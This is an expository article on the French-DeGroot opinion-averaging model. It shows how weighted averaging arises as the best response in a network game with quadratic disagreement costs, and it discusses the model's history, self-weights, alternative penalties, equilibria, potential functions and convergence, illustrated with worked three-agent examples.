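# French-DeGroot opinion averaging as the best response in a network game with quadratic payoffs

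## The averaging rule and the idea of a game on a network

The French-DeGroot model describes mathematically how members of a group change their opinions by listening to one another. Each member holds an opinion, expressed as a number, and at regular intervals replaces it with a weighted average of the group's opinions, in which some people's views count more than others'. This is a rule of thumb, with no weighing of evidence and no apparent goal. The same rule is also the exact solution of an optimisation problem in which each person chooses the opinion that minimises the sum of squared differences from their neighbours' opinions, using the same weights. Averaging can therefore be read as a move in a game whose players all try to stay close to the people they listen to. This reading raises questions that the rule alone does not, such as which outcome would suit the players best and whether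 real people have the motive assumed in the game.

### The rule

Call the opinions x_1 to x_n, one for each of n agents (the usual neutral word for the people in such a model). An opinion is a real number, for instance a position between 0 and 1 on some issue. Agent i gives agent j a weight w_ij. No weight is negative, and the weights that any one agent hands out add up to 1, so that, as Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) put it in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, they are like a finite resource which the agent divides between itself and the others. In each round,

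x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t).

The influence matrix W contains all the weights, with one row per listener, so the update for everyone is x(t+1) = W x(t). The weights stay the same from round to round.

An agent may also give weight to its own current opinion. The higher this self-weight, w_ii, the more firmly the agent holds to that opinion. An agent with a self-weight of 0 relies entirely on the others, while agents with a self-weight of 1 never change their opinions and are known as stubborn agents, or zealots.

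### French, Harary and DeGroot

John R. P. French Jr., a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, arrived at the averaging rule while studying power. In his 1956 paper "A Formal Theory of Social Power", he tried to work out how much control each member has over where a group ends up, given who influences whom. He modelled influence on mechanical forces. When A tells B an opinion, A creates a force on B towards agreement, and B's tendency to keep the old opinion creates an opposing force. The first force is proportional to the distance between their opinions, and the second to how far B has moved. In one unit of time, B moves to the point where the two forces cancel. If both forces grow at the same rate with distance, that point is halfway, so if B starts at 0 and A is at 1, B moves to 0.5. With two influencers of the same strength, B moves to the mean of the three opinions.

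French used "equilibrium point" to mean a balance of forces, like the resting place of a ring between springs, which nobody in the theory chooses. Punishment is one of the things that can give A power over B (expertise is another), but it only affects the strength of the pull, and French gave B no payoff to maximise. At least one contemporary regarded French's approach and game theory as separate. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl quoted French's definition of power as an example of an approach radically different from his own, and then added, "Game theory provides still another approach."

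French stated his conditions for agreement without proofs. The mathematician Frank Harary corrected and proved them in a chapter of Dorwin Cartwright's collection *Studies in Social Power* (1959). He noticed that the group's later opinions can be found by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by itself, which is also how one computes the long-run behaviour of a Markov chain (a random process that moves between states, with the odds of each move depending only on the current state). Existing theorems about Markov chains could therefore be applied to social power. Harary also loosened French's assumption, in the main version of his theory, that all existing influences are equally strong. He let the strength of opposition differ from person to person because many experiments had found large individual differences in it. He proposed thinking of opposition as the power of a person's present opinion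 over their next one, which is a good description of the self-weight.

A small case illustrates French's idea of social power. Three people stand in a line, and each gives equal weight to their own opinion and those of their immediate neighbors. They eventually come to share one opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate that the middle person's starting opinion makes up 3/7 of it, and each of the others' makes up 2/7. These fractions are their social powers. The middle person's is larger only because more people listen to that person.

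The statistician Morris DeGroot addressed a different problem in his 1974 paper "Reaching a Consensus". Several experts each have a probability distribution for some unknown quantity, and somebody needs a single distribution. *Some Selected Consensus Approaches*, a paper by Abramson from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, summarises DeGroot's procedure. Each expert assigns a weight to every expert's distribution, replaces their own with the weighted average, and then repeats the step with the same weights. The weights can be any non-negative numbers as long as each expert's add up to 1, so French's equal splits are a special case. Each expert can do the revision alone, and nobody needs to see the whole group.

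Before DeGroot's rule, one proposal defined the consensus of a set of experts as the outcome of a betting game like those run at racetracks, where the experts stake money according to their probabilities and the pool sets the odds. Finding that outcome meant solving a fairly demanding optimisation problem. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, weighted averaging came in as a simpler substitute, and DeGroot then made it iterative. So the averaging rule entered statistics partly as a way of avoiding a game. That game differs from the one now used to derive the rule, because the bettors were playing for winnings and had no wish to agree with each other. French, Harary and DeGroot did not use payoffs.

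DeGroot's procedure was a recommendation to experts, and it did poorly in an early test as a description of what they do. Abramson reports an experiment by Herbert Moskowitz and Steve Bajgier in which groups estimated quantities such as the share of Purdue students on academic probation. Constant weights predicted the groups' revisions badly. The weights shifted between rounds, and members with narrower distributions, who were in effect more certain, tended to receive more weight.

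Friedkin and Johnsen (1997) treated the work of all three men as a single line of theory, dating from the 1950s, about how a network of influence produces either consensus or a stable pattern of disagreement. The model's double name reflects that later view.

### Three agents

The following group of three will serve as the standing example.

| Listener | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 | Opinion at the start | Opinion after one round |
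|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Agent 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Agent 1's new opinion is 3/4 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.55. Agent 2 moves to 0.5, the midpoint of 0 and 1, and agent 3 moves to 0.2, the midpoint of 0 and 0.4. All three update simultaneously, using the previous round's opinions.

The table can be drawn as a network with a dot for each agent and an arrow from agent j to agent i wherever w_ij is positive, so that arrows point in the direction of influence. Each arrow is labelled with its weight. Here there are six arrows, two between each pair of agents. The network is directed because the two weights in a pair can differ. For example, agent 1 gives agent 2 a weight of 3/4, while agent 2 gives agent 1 a weight of 1/2. *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents*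 (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite convention, drawing the arrow from the listener to the person listened to. An agent's neighbours are the agents to whom it gives weight.

A row lists the weights one agent gives to each agent's opinion, and these always add up to 1. The weights an agent receives are in its column, and their total can be anything from 0 to 3 in a group of three. The column totals here are 1 for agent 1, 1.25 for agent 2 and 0.75 for agent 3.

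All the self-weights are 0, which French's theory rules out because people in it always count their own opinion. Agent 1's unequal split fits his theory better, since French let one person have more power over a listener than another, though most of his theorems deal with influences of equal strength. The example belongs to DeGroot's more general version. Because the agents ignore their own opinions, agents 1 and 3 swap order in the first round, moving from 0 and 1 to 0.55 and 0.2. A second round gives 0.425, 0.375 and 0.525. The gap between the highest and lowest opinion falls from 1 to 0.35 to 0.15, and it approaches 0 with further rounds.

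### Games

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of available choices for each player, and a payoff for each player, which is a number that depends on everyone's choices. Players want a high payoff. It is often easier to work with the negative of the payoff, called the cost, which players want to keep low. The two formulations are equivalent. A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the highest payoff when the others' choices are held fixed. A Nash equilibrium consists of one choice for each player, where every choice is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone.

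In a network game, a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and those of its neighbours. In the standard case, players want to do what their neighbours do. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) defines a network coordination game as one in which a player receives a positive payoff, proportional to the strength of the tie, from each neighbour who has made the same choice, and nothing from the others. Researchers use such games to model the spread of conventions and social norms.

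Suppose the three agents above each choose between two messaging apps, A and B, and that sharing an app with a neighbour is worth the weight on that neighbour. Agent 2 uses A and agent 3 uses B. For agent 1, A is worth 3/4 and B is worth 1/4, so A is the best response. Now suppose B is the better app, so that a match on B is worth 1 + α times a match on A with the same neighbour. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) uses a payoff of this form. Agent 1 then prefers B only when (1 + α)/4 exceeds 3/4, that is, when α exceeds 2.

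This game has two Nash equilibria, one with everyone on A and one with everyone on B. A two-one split is not an equilibrium, because the person alone on an app does better by joining the other two. Everyone on A is an equilibrium however good B is, because anyone who switched alone would have nobody to talk to.

Unlike a choice of app, an opinion on a scale can be close to a neighbour's without matching it exactly. Liang and colleagues cast the French-DeGroot model as a network game by letting each player choose any number in an interval and making the payoff fall with the squared distance from each neighbour. The averaging rule is then a best response, so when all players average at once, they all best-respond at once. This play is short-sighted because agent 1 responds to the previous opinions of agents 2 and 3 without accounting for the fact that they are changing too.

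### Why put a game behind the rule

The first benefit of modelling averaging as a game is that it gives people a motive to average. French's forces give the distance that B moves, and DeGroot's weights give the mixture that an expert should adopt, but neither explains what a person gains by moving exactly that far. A payoff does, and it commits the modeller to an assumption that could be wrong. If people mind large disagreements less than the payoff implies, they should not be averaging. Some recent papers start with the motive. *Coordination Games on Multiplex Networks* (2026), for example, introduces its agents as minimisers of a cost of disagreement and derives the averaging matrix from that minimisation. Showing that a payoff can produce the rule is not evidence that it does. People might average because of something like French's forces, or because they were advised to.

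A game also lets us say which outcomes are better for the agents. We can use the averaging rule to work out where the three agents will end up, but not whether they would have been happier somewhere else. In the app game, each agent gets 1 if everyone is on A and 1 + α if everyone is on B, so a group on A is stuck in the worse of two equilibria. We can compare opinions in the same way once disagreement lowers an agent's payoff.

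People want things besides agreement, and a game can include each of these as another term in the payoff. *Discord and Harmony in Networks* (2021), an economics paper, gives each player a favourite action and a payoff that depends on both that action and what the neighbours do. It also interprets the weight w_ij as the chance that i meets j. I think the game offers little advantage for simple additions, since one can add a constant pull towards a favourite opinion to the averaging rule by hand. The advantage is clearer when the additions are of different kinds. Liang and colleagues give each agent an opinion on a continuous scale and a yes-or-no action. The payoff rewards coordinating actions and penalises both distance from others' opinions and acting against one's own opinion. It is not obvious how to write an updating rule for such an agent directly, but one can derive it from the best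 response. The action flips when a weighted sum of the neighbours' actions and opinions crosses zero, and the new opinion is a weighted average of the neighbours' opinions and the agent's own new action.

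## Deriving the weighted average from a squared penalty

Give agent i the payoff

−½ Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)²

where the sum runs over the agents to whom i gives weight. This is the payoff with which Liang and colleagues turn the model into a game. The ½ only cancels a 2 that appears on differentiating, and the cost figures below leave it out. Assume for the moment that all self-weights are 0, as they are in the three-agent example.

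### The best response

Let z be an opinion that agent i is considering while the others stay where they are. The slope of the payoff at z is

Σ_j w_ij (x_j − z) = Σ_j w_ij x_j − z,

where the second step uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. The slope is 0 when z equals Σ_j w_ij x_j, the weighted mean of the neighbours' opinions, and that is the French-DeGroot update. Because the slope falls steadily as z rises, the payoff climbs until this point and declines after it, so there is exactly one best response. The left-hand side is also a sum of pulls. Each neighbour pulls agent i with a strength equal to the weight times the distance, and at the mean the pulls cancel.

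The same result follows without calculus. Call the weighted mean m, and write each gap z − x_j as (z − m) + (m − x_j). Squaring and adding up gives

Σ_j w_ij (z − x_j)² = (z − m)² + Σ_j w_ij (x_j − m)².

Squaring also produces a cross term, 2(z − m) Σ_j w_ij (m − x_j), which vanishes because the sum equals m − m. On the right-hand side, only (z − m)² depends on agent i's choice. The other term measures how widely the neighbours' opinions are spread around m, and agent i cannot change it.

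In the standing example, agent 1's neighbours hold opinions 0.4 and 1. If agent 1 stays at 0, its penalty is 3/4 × 0.16 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.37. Moving to the weighted mean, 0.55, reduces the penalty to 3/4 × 0.0225 + 1/4 × 0.2025 = 0.0675. The remaining 0.0675 comes only from the disagreement between agents 2 and 3, so agent 1 cannot remove it by changing its own opinion.

The saving is 0.3025, which is 0.55². An agent that moves to the mean always saves the square of the distance it moves, so agent 3 saves 0.64 by moving 0.8, and agent 2 saves 0.01 by moving 0.1. These savings assume that the other agents stay put, but in the French-DeGroot model they all move at the same time. Agent 3 moves to 0.2, where its cost would be 0.04 if the other two were still at 0 and 0.4. Because they have moved to 0.55 and 0.5, its cost is about 0.106.

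Because the cost is a constant plus the squared distance from m, an agent who cannot choose freely does best with the permitted choice closest to m. On a questionnaire that offers only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, agent 1 would tick 0.5.

Limiting players to an interval that contains everyone's opinions does not change their best responses, because a mean with non-negative weights lies between the lowest and highest opinions in it. Liang and colleagues let players choose any number from −1 to 1, and if all opinions start in that range, no player's best response falls outside it. Xu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and consensus analysis of a class of best-response opinion dynamics*, use the same observation for a wider class of penalties, as a step in proving that opinions converge.

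If the weights add up to S instead of 1, the slope becomes Σ_j w_ij x_j − S z, and the best response is Σ_j w_ij x_j / S. If agent 1's weights were 0.6 and 0.2, the best response would still be 0.55, because only the ratio of the weights matters. Leaving out the division would give 0.44, which has no good interpretation. If we relabelled the scale to run from 1 to 2, the neighbours would be at 1.4 and 2, and the undivided sum would be 1.24, below both of them.

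Multiplying all of a person's disagreement weights by ten leaves their best response unchanged, because only the proportions between the weights matter. The size of the weights matters only when the payoff contains another term that competes with them. *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren, 2012) adds a squared penalty, with a weight of 1, for departing from a fixed internal opinion. The best response then divides by 1 + S, where S is the sum of the person's weights on their neighbours, so a larger S brings the person closer to the neighbours' weighted average. Without this added penalty, a person with no neighbours has S = 0 and a payoff of 0 everywhere, so every opinion is equally good.

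### An agent's weight on itself

The French-DeGroot model also allows an agent to give weight to its own current opinion, and in that case the derivation above does not produce the rule. Let the sum in agent i's payoff run over everybody, including i. The extra term is w_ii (x_i − x_i)², which is 0 whatever x_i may be. If agent i moves to z, both copies of x_i become z. The term has no bearing on the choice, the other weights add up to 1 − w_ii, and the best response is

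Σ_{j≠i} w_ij x_j / (1 − w_ii).

The best response does not depend on the agent's own current opinion. Suppose agent 1 keeps half its weight on itself and divides the rest between agents 2 and 3 in the same proportions as before, which gives them 3/8 and 1/8. The French-DeGroot update moves agent 1's opinion from 0 to 3/8 × 0.4 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.275. The strict best response is 0.275 / 0.5 = 0.55, the same as if agent 1 had no self-weight.

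French's B, who went halfway to A, would go all the way if B's payoff depended only on the distance from A.

This is easy to miss because x_i stands for both the opinion the agent is choosing and the one it held in the previous round. Liang and colleagues sum over all players, place no restriction on the self-weights, and give the French-DeGroot average as the best response without comment. That is correct only if the self-weights are 0 or the x_i inside the sum is last round's opinion. Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics*, define agent i's cost as a function of its own choice and everyone else's opinions, but one line later they minimise a sum that also includes agent i's own previous opinion.

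The discrepancy does not change the points at which opinions can rest. An agent stays put under French-DeGroot when x_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j. Moving w_ii x_i to the left and dividing by 1 − w_ii gives the condition for a strict best response. But opinions can move quite differently over time. Two people who start at 0 and 1 and have only each other as neighbours will swap opinions for ever if both make strict best responses at the same time. If they follow French-DeGroot with half the weight on their own opinions, both reach 0.5 after one round.

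The formula also fails for zealots, agents with a self-weight of 1, because it divides by 0. A zealot's payoff is 0 at every opinion, so every opinion is a best response, including the one it already holds.

The simplest fix is to require zeros on the diagonal of W. Golub and Jackson (2011) mention the issue in a footnote in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*. They interpret averaging in two ways. In one, people play a coordination game, for example over which language or technology to use, and the self-weight is 0 because nobody gains anything by matching their own earlier choice. In the other, people estimate an unknown quantity, and they naturally count their own estimate alongside their neighbours'. If the initial estimates are independent draws from normal distributions around the true value, a Bayesian statistician would recommend averaging in the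 first round, and a person's own draw is as much evidence as anyone else's.

Golub and Jackson can leave the matter in a footnote because they study large random networks in which people have many links, so the effect of adding a link to oneself shrinks to nothing as the network grows. In a group of three the effect is substantial, as the gap between 0.275 and 0.55 shows. Zeros on the diagonal keep the game simple, but they exclude French's theory and most of the small groups that psychologists study.

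One can instead charge the agent for changing its mind. Anufriev, Borissov and Pakhnin (2021), in *Dissonance Minimization and Conversation in Social Networks*, have each agent choose a new opinion z that minimises

(z − x_i(t))² + Σ_{j≠i} d_ij (z − x_j(t))²,

where d_ij is agent i's sensitivity to disagreement with j. They appeal to the psychology of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding or meeting conflicting views. The first part of the expression is discomfort at being inconsistent with oneself and the rest is discomfort at disagreeing with others. Since x_i(t) is now a fixed number from the past, its term survives. The best response is a weighted average in which agent i's own last opinion has a weight of 1/(1 + D) and neighbour j's has d_ij/(1 + D), where D is the total of agent i's sensitivities. For agent 1, sensitivities of 3/4 and 1/4 add up to 1 and reproduce the weights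 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, so the best response is 0.275.

This payoff is also the closest to French's own account, since setting the slope of the expression above to 0 gives exactly his balance between the pull of others and the resistance to moving. A spring's pull is proportional to its stretch and its energy to the square of the stretch, so the cost that the agent minimises corresponds to the total energy of French's springs. A zealot, meaning an agent that is insensitive to everyone else, has D = 0 and a self-weight of 1, and its only best response is to keep its current opinion.

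The drawback is that the payoff changes from round to round. After agent 1 moves to 0.275, the penalty for inconsistency is measured from 0.275. Covering a distance in k equal moves therefore incurs 1/k of the total inconsistency penalty of covering it in a single move. An agent who disliked inconsistency and looked ahead would take advantage of this by moving in small steps, but the agents in the model do not look ahead. Bindel and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring inconsistency from an internal opinion that never changes, but this gives a different rule from French-DeGroot, one in which people never entirely abandon their initial opinions.

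Partial adjustment leaves the payoff alone and changes the behaviour. Agents work out their best response but go only part of the way:

x_i(t+1) = β x_i(t) + (1 − β) × best response.

Partial adjustment is exactly the French-DeGroot update when β equals w_ii and the best response is the strict one, which leaves out the agent's own opinion. Agent 1 with β = 1/2 goes halfway from 0 to 0.55 and again reaches 0.275. Xu and colleagues use partial adjustment with the same β for every agent, arguing that real opinions tend to change gradually. For some penalties other than the square, it also allows compromises that would not otherwise occur. But the best response Xu and colleagues use already includes the agent's current opinion, so inertia is counted twice. With β = 1/2 and a self-weight of 1/2, agent 1 would in effect put 3/4 of its weight on itself and move only to 0.1375.

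Gradual change describes people fairly well, but an agent that stops halfway could raise its own payoff by moving further. Its loss is smaller than the remaining distance suggests, because the cost is flat near its minimum. At 0.275, agent 1 has gone half the distance and made three quarters of the possible reduction in its cost of disagreement, which is now 0.143. Still, partial adjustment doesn't explain why every agent with a self-weight would move exactly as far as the rule requires.

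A penalty for moving and partial adjustment produce the same numbers here, but they predict different responses when disagreement matters more to an agent. Suppose disagreement matters twice as much to agent 1, so that its sensitivities rise to 3/2 and 1/2. If it faces a penalty for moving, its self-weight falls to 1/3 and it moves to about 0.367. If it adjusts partially, with β as a fixed habit, it still moves to 0.275, because the strict best response does not depend on the overall scale of its sensitivities. An experimenter who could raise the penalty for disagreeing could tell the two apart by checking whether people moved further.

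The penalty for moving seems the best of these options for anyone who wants self-weights to be positive and averaging to be optimal. But it requires assuming that people dislike departing from their latest opinion, whatever it is.

### Who wrote the derivation down

The derivation has no single original source. Anufriev and colleagues report that it is "folk wisdom" in the literature on DeGroot's model, and they use it mainly as a benchmark for their own model, in which people tailor what they say to their audience before revising their beliefs.

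Liang and colleagues credit the game version to *Cooperative Control and Potential Games* (Marden, Arslan and Shamma, 2009), a control engineering paper that covers consensus alongside problems such as covering an area with sensors. In this kind of engineering, the designer chooses the agents' payoffs, so nobody has to ask whether the agents really have them.

Golub and Jackson studied how much longer a society takes to agree when people associate mostly with others like themselves. They offered the coordination game as one simple interpretation of averaging, so that their result would cover conventions as well as beliefs. Xu and colleagues credit Groeber, Lorenz and Schweitzer (2014) and Ferraioli and Ventre (2019) with interpreting DeGroot's model as a best response to social pressure. The title of the 2014 paper calls dissonance minimisation a "microfoundation" of social influence. Mei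 and colleagues replaced the exponent 2 in the cost with a general exponent and argued against the quadratic case.

Bindel and colleagues wanted to measure how much a group loses by failing to agree, so they needed a cost function. They reasoned that people average in the standard models, that averaging is equivalent to minimising a quadratic cost, and that people therefore incur that cost. The equivalence holds, but it does not show that people incur the quadratic cost, because other costs lead to the same averaging.

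### Other payoffs with the same best response

Adding a term that agent i cannot influence to its payoff does not change its choice. If agent 1 also dislikes disagreement between its two neighbours, so that its cost includes an extra (x_2 − x_3)², it still moves to 0.55. Its choice also stays the same if we subtract the spread of the neighbours' opinions, which leaves a cost of (z − m)². Agent 1 then cares only about matching the neighbours' weighted average m, not about its distance from each neighbour.

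Golub and Jackson describe their agents in both ways. In their introduction, an agent finds it optimal to match its neighbours' average behaviour, while in their formula, it loses something for every neighbour who behaves differently. An observer who saw only choices could not tell these agents apart, but at 0.55 the first loses nothing and the second loses 0.0675. Any estimate of how badly off a divided group is therefore depends on which kind of agent is assumed.

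The range of possible costs is wider still, since squaring (z − m)² again, or taking its square root, also leaves the minimum at m. A natural way to narrow it is to require each neighbour to contribute a separate penalty that depends only on the gap, so that the cost is Σ_j w_ij φ(z − x_j) for some smooth function φ. If the weighted mean must also be the best response for all weights and opinions, φ has to be the square.

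Two neighbours are enough to prove it. Place one of them a distance u below z and the other a distance v above it. For z to be their weighted mean, the lower one must have weight v/(u + v) and the upper one u/(u + v). If z is the best response, the slope of the cost there is 0, which after multiplying by u + v means that

v φ′(u) + u φ′(−v) = 0, or φ′(u)/u = φ′(−v)/(−v).

The left side of the second equation depends only on u and the right side only on v, and we can choose u and v independently. Both sides must therefore equal the same constant c, so φ′(d) = c d for every gap d. The only functions with this derivative are (c/2) d² plus a constant, and c must be positive for the mean to be the unique minimizer.

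The proof relies on letting the weights vary. Agents 2 and 3 in the standing example split their weight evenly between two neighbours, so they would move to the same midpoints, 0.5 and 0.2, if the penalty were the fourth power of the gap instead of its square. Agent 1's weights are uneven, and with fourth powers it would move to about 0.646 instead of the weighted average, because the distant agent 3 would count for more. An experiment in which every subject gave equal weight to two others therefore could not show whether the penalty was a square.

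The other condition, that only the gap matters, is just as important. Without it the square has many rivals, known as Bregman divergences. To construct one, take any smooth function F that curves upwards everywhere, and draw the tangent to it at z. The divergence between a neighbour's opinion x_j and z is the height of F above this tangent at x_j:

F(x_j) − F(z) − F′(z)(x_j − z).

If F(x) = x², this penalty is the squared gap. For other choices of F, the same gap can carry a larger penalty in one part of the scale than in another. The slope with respect to z is still F″(z)(z − x_j), where F″ is the second derivative of F. The weighted sum of these slopes over the neighbours is F″(z)(z − m), which is negative below m and positive above it. The weighted mean is therefore again the only best response, whatever the weights.

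For example, the opinions may be probabilities, as they were for DeGroot's experts. Taking F(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) then gives the relative entropy, which statisticians use to measure how bad a forecast of z is for someone who believes the true probability is x_j. Here are agent 1's costs with its original weights of 3/4 and 1/4.

| What agent 1 minimises | Cost at 0 | Cost at 0.55 | Best response |
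|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap to each neighbour | 0.37 | 0.0675 | 0.55 |
| Squared gap to the neighbours' mean | 0.3025 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Relative entropy with each neighbour | infinite | 0.183 | 0.55 |
| Fourth power of the gap to each neighbour | 0.269 | 0.011 | 0.646 |

Under relative entropy, agent 1's starting position has an infinite penalty, because agent 1 is certain that something is false while its neighbours think it possible and one of them, agent 3, is certain it is true. With squared gaps, the penalty for the same position is finite, but the best response is the same under both penalties.

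The proof with two neighbours also shows why this can happen. If the penalty can be any smooth function of z and x_j, the proof still holds, except that c can vary with z. The slope of each penalty must then be some positive factor g(z) times the gap, as it is for a Bregman divergence, where the factor is F″. For relative entropy g(z) is 1/(z(1 − z)), which is 4 at an opinion of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. The same disagreement therefore pulls much harder on a person who is nearly certain than on a person in the middle. But the factor multiplies every neighbour's pull equally, so it cancels when the pulls balance. If the payoff had another term without this factor, such as an ordinary squared penalty for leaving one's last opinion, the factor would not cancel, and the best response would no longer be an average with fixed weights.

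## Equilibria and repeated best response when agents care only about agreement

Agents with a squared penalty for disagreement and no other motive are in Nash equilibrium when each opinion equals the weighted mean of the neighbours' opinions. For the whole group at once, the condition is

W x = x.

The equilibria are therefore the opinions that a round of French-DeGroot averaging leaves unchanged, whatever the self-weights.

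### Which opinions are equilibria

If everyone holds the same opinion c, every weighted mean is also c, so every consensus is an equilibrium. In a strongly connected network, where each agent influences every other directly or through intermediaries, there are no other equilibria. In any equilibrium, an agent with the highest opinion holds a weighted mean of its neighbours' opinions. None of these is higher than its own, so all of them must equal it. The same reasoning applies to the neighbours' neighbours, and eventually to everyone.

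In the standing example each agent listens to both of the others, so the equilibria are the states in which all three hold the same opinion c, for any c. These states form a continuum, and at each of them every agent's cost is 0, the lowest possible. In the app game everyone was better off on B than on A, but agents who care only about agreement are equally well off agreeing on 0 or on 1, so their payoffs alone don't determine which consensus they will reach. That depends on where they start and how they move, unless the payoff contains something more. Even a slight attachment to prejudices, for example, leaves only one equilibrium.

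Restrictions on what agents may choose can narrow the continuum of equilibria. Ampeliotis and Berberidis (2020), in *Potential Games for Distributed Constrained Consensus*, study devices that must agree on an estimate, such as the position of a signal source, when each device's own measurements rule out some answers. They prove that every equilibrium is still a consensus if at least one answer is acceptable to all devices and the devices form a connected network with two-way links. For example, if three devices accept values from 0 to 0.5, 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.4 to 1, they could settle on any value between 0.4 and 0.5.

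Disagreement can be an equilibrium when the network contains more than one closed group, meaning a strongly connected set of agents who give no weight to anyone outside it. Suppose agents 1 and 2 listen only to each other, agents 3 and 4 listen only to each other, and agent 5 splits its weight equally between agents 1 and 3. If the first pair agrees on 0 and the second on 1, agent 5's best response is 0.5, and no agent gains by changing its opinion. Agents 1 to 4 have zero loss. Agent 5 has a loss of 0.25, which would rise to 0.5 if it adopted either pair's opinion.

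In general, one can freely choose an opinion for each closed group, and W x = x then determines the opinions of all the remaining agents. A zealot is a closed group of one. Proskurnikov and Tempo give the example of an agent who puts a third of its weight on itself and a third on each of two zealots. This agent's opinion ends up halfway between those of the zealots, whatever it was at the start.

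### Potential functions

Some games have a potential function, a single function of all players' choices that reflects each player's incentives. If the potential is exact, then whenever one player alone changes its choice, the function changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. When players improve their own payoffs one at a time, each change therefore raises the potential, so they can never return to an earlier state.

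The agreement game has an exact potential when the weights are symmetric, that is, when w_ij = w_ji for every pair. If we leave out the payoff's factor of ½, as the cost figures do, the potential is

Φ(x) = −Σ w_ij (x_i − x_j)²,

where the sum counts each pair once. When agent i moves, only the pairs that include i change, and those terms add up to agent i's payoff. Ampeliotis and Berberidis use a function of this kind to prove their result about equilibria. The function has no local peaks other than its highest points, where it equals 0, and in a connected network it equals 0 only at consensus. Φ is equally high at every consensus, though, so a potential does no better than the payoffs at saying which one the agents will reach.

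If the weights are not symmetric, a pair's term would have to carry the weight w_ij for agent i and w_ji for agent j. A weighted potential gets round this by allowing a positive factor π_i for each player, so that the function changes by π_i times the change in the player's payoff. It exists when one can find positive numbers that satisfy

π_i w_ij = π_j w_ji

for every pair. The products π_i w_ij then take the place of the weights in Φ. In French's line of three people, for instance, the people at the ends give the middle person a weight of 1/2 and the middle person gives each of them 1/3. The weights are not symmetric, but the factors 2, 3 and 2 work, because 2 × 1/2 = 3 × 1/3. More generally, if all links run both ways and everyone splits their weight equally, the number of neighbours a person has will serve as the factor.

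The standing example has no such factors. They would have to satisfy π_1 w_12 = π_2 w_21, π_2 w_23 = π_3 w_32 and π_3 w_31 = π_1 w_13. Multiplying the three equations together cancels the factors and leaves

w_12 w_23 w_31 = w_13 w_32 w_21.

The left side is 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/16 and the right side is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16.

This condition is known in probability theory as Kolmogorov's criterion for Markov chains. Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021), in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, interpret it as requiring a common ranking of who matters to whom. The link between agents 1 and 2 matters more to agent 1, who gives it weight 3/4, than to agent 2, who gives it 1/2. The link between agents 2 and 3 matters equally to both. A common ranking would therefore require the link between agents 1 and 3 to matter more to agent 1 than to agent 3, but agent 1 gives it only 1/4 and agent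 3 gives it 1/2.

Bayer and colleagues study a different game, in which players produce goods that benefit or harm their neighbours. They prove that a quadratic function whose peaks match the players' best responses exists only if the links pass this test, every link runs both ways, and no link helps one side while harming the other. The same algebra applies to the agreement game because best responses are linear there too.

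### When everyone moves at once

If self-weights are 0, simultaneous best response is the French-DeGroot iteration. To find out where it leads, look for positive numbers π_1 to π_n that add up to 1 and satisfy

Σ_i π_i w_ij = π_j

for every agent j. The average of opinions with these weights never changes, because the π-weighted average of W x is the π-weighted average of x. So if the opinions approach a common value, it must be Σ_i π_i x_i(0). The number π_i is agent i's influence on the outcome, the social power that French was after.

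In the standing example, the equations are π_1 = ½π_2 + ½π_3, π_2 = ¾π_1 + ½π_3 and π_3 = ¼π_1 + ½π_2. With influences summing to 1, the solution is π = (6/18, 7/18, 5/18). The group therefore converges to 7/18 × 0.4 + 5/18 × 1 = 13/30, or about 0.433, and after five rounds all three opinions lie between 0.415 and 0.45. Agent 3 receives a quarter of the total weight that agents assign, but its influence is slightly higher, at 5/18, because agent 2, the most influential agent, places half its weight on agent 3.

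If the game has a weighted potential, its factors are proportional to these influences, because the factors satisfy π_i w_ij = π_j w_ji, and summing this over i gives the equation above. In a network of two-way links with equal splits, an agent's influence is therefore proportional to its number of neighbours, as Ghaderi and Srikant (2012) point out in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*.

Repeated best response need not converge when all agents update at the same time. Suppose four agents in a ring each give half their weight to each neighbour, and their opinions are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 in order around the ring. Agents 1 and 3 both move to 0.6, the mean of 0.2 and 1, while agents 2 and 4 both move to 0.3. The two pairs then swap opinions in every later round. Ghaderi and Srikant show that in any ring with an even number of agents, each agent ends up alternating between the average starting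 opinion of the odd-numbered agents and that of the even-numbered agents. The ring has symmetric weights and hence an exact potential, but a potential does not guarantee convergence when neighbours move together.

The oscillation dies out if each agent puts a small weight ε on its own current opinion. The gap between the two halves is then multiplied by −(1 − 2ε) each round instead of by −1. With ε = 0.1, a gap of 0.3 becomes −0.24, then 0.192, and the four agents settle at 0.45. Ghaderi and Srikant find that the final opinion is the same for any shared ε between 0 and 1. They argue that in practice nobody completely ignores their previous opinion, although a strict best response requires doing so.

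A cycle is a route along the arrows that leads back to the agent where it began, and a network is aperiodic if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. According to the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a strongly connected network reaches consensus from all initial opinions if and only if it is aperiodic, and otherwise opinions fail to settle for almost all initial opinions. The standing example is aperiodic because it has cycles of lengths 2 and 3, but an even ring is not, because all its cycles have even length. If any agent in a strongly connected network has some self-weight, the network is aperiodic, since self-weight adds a cycle of length 1.

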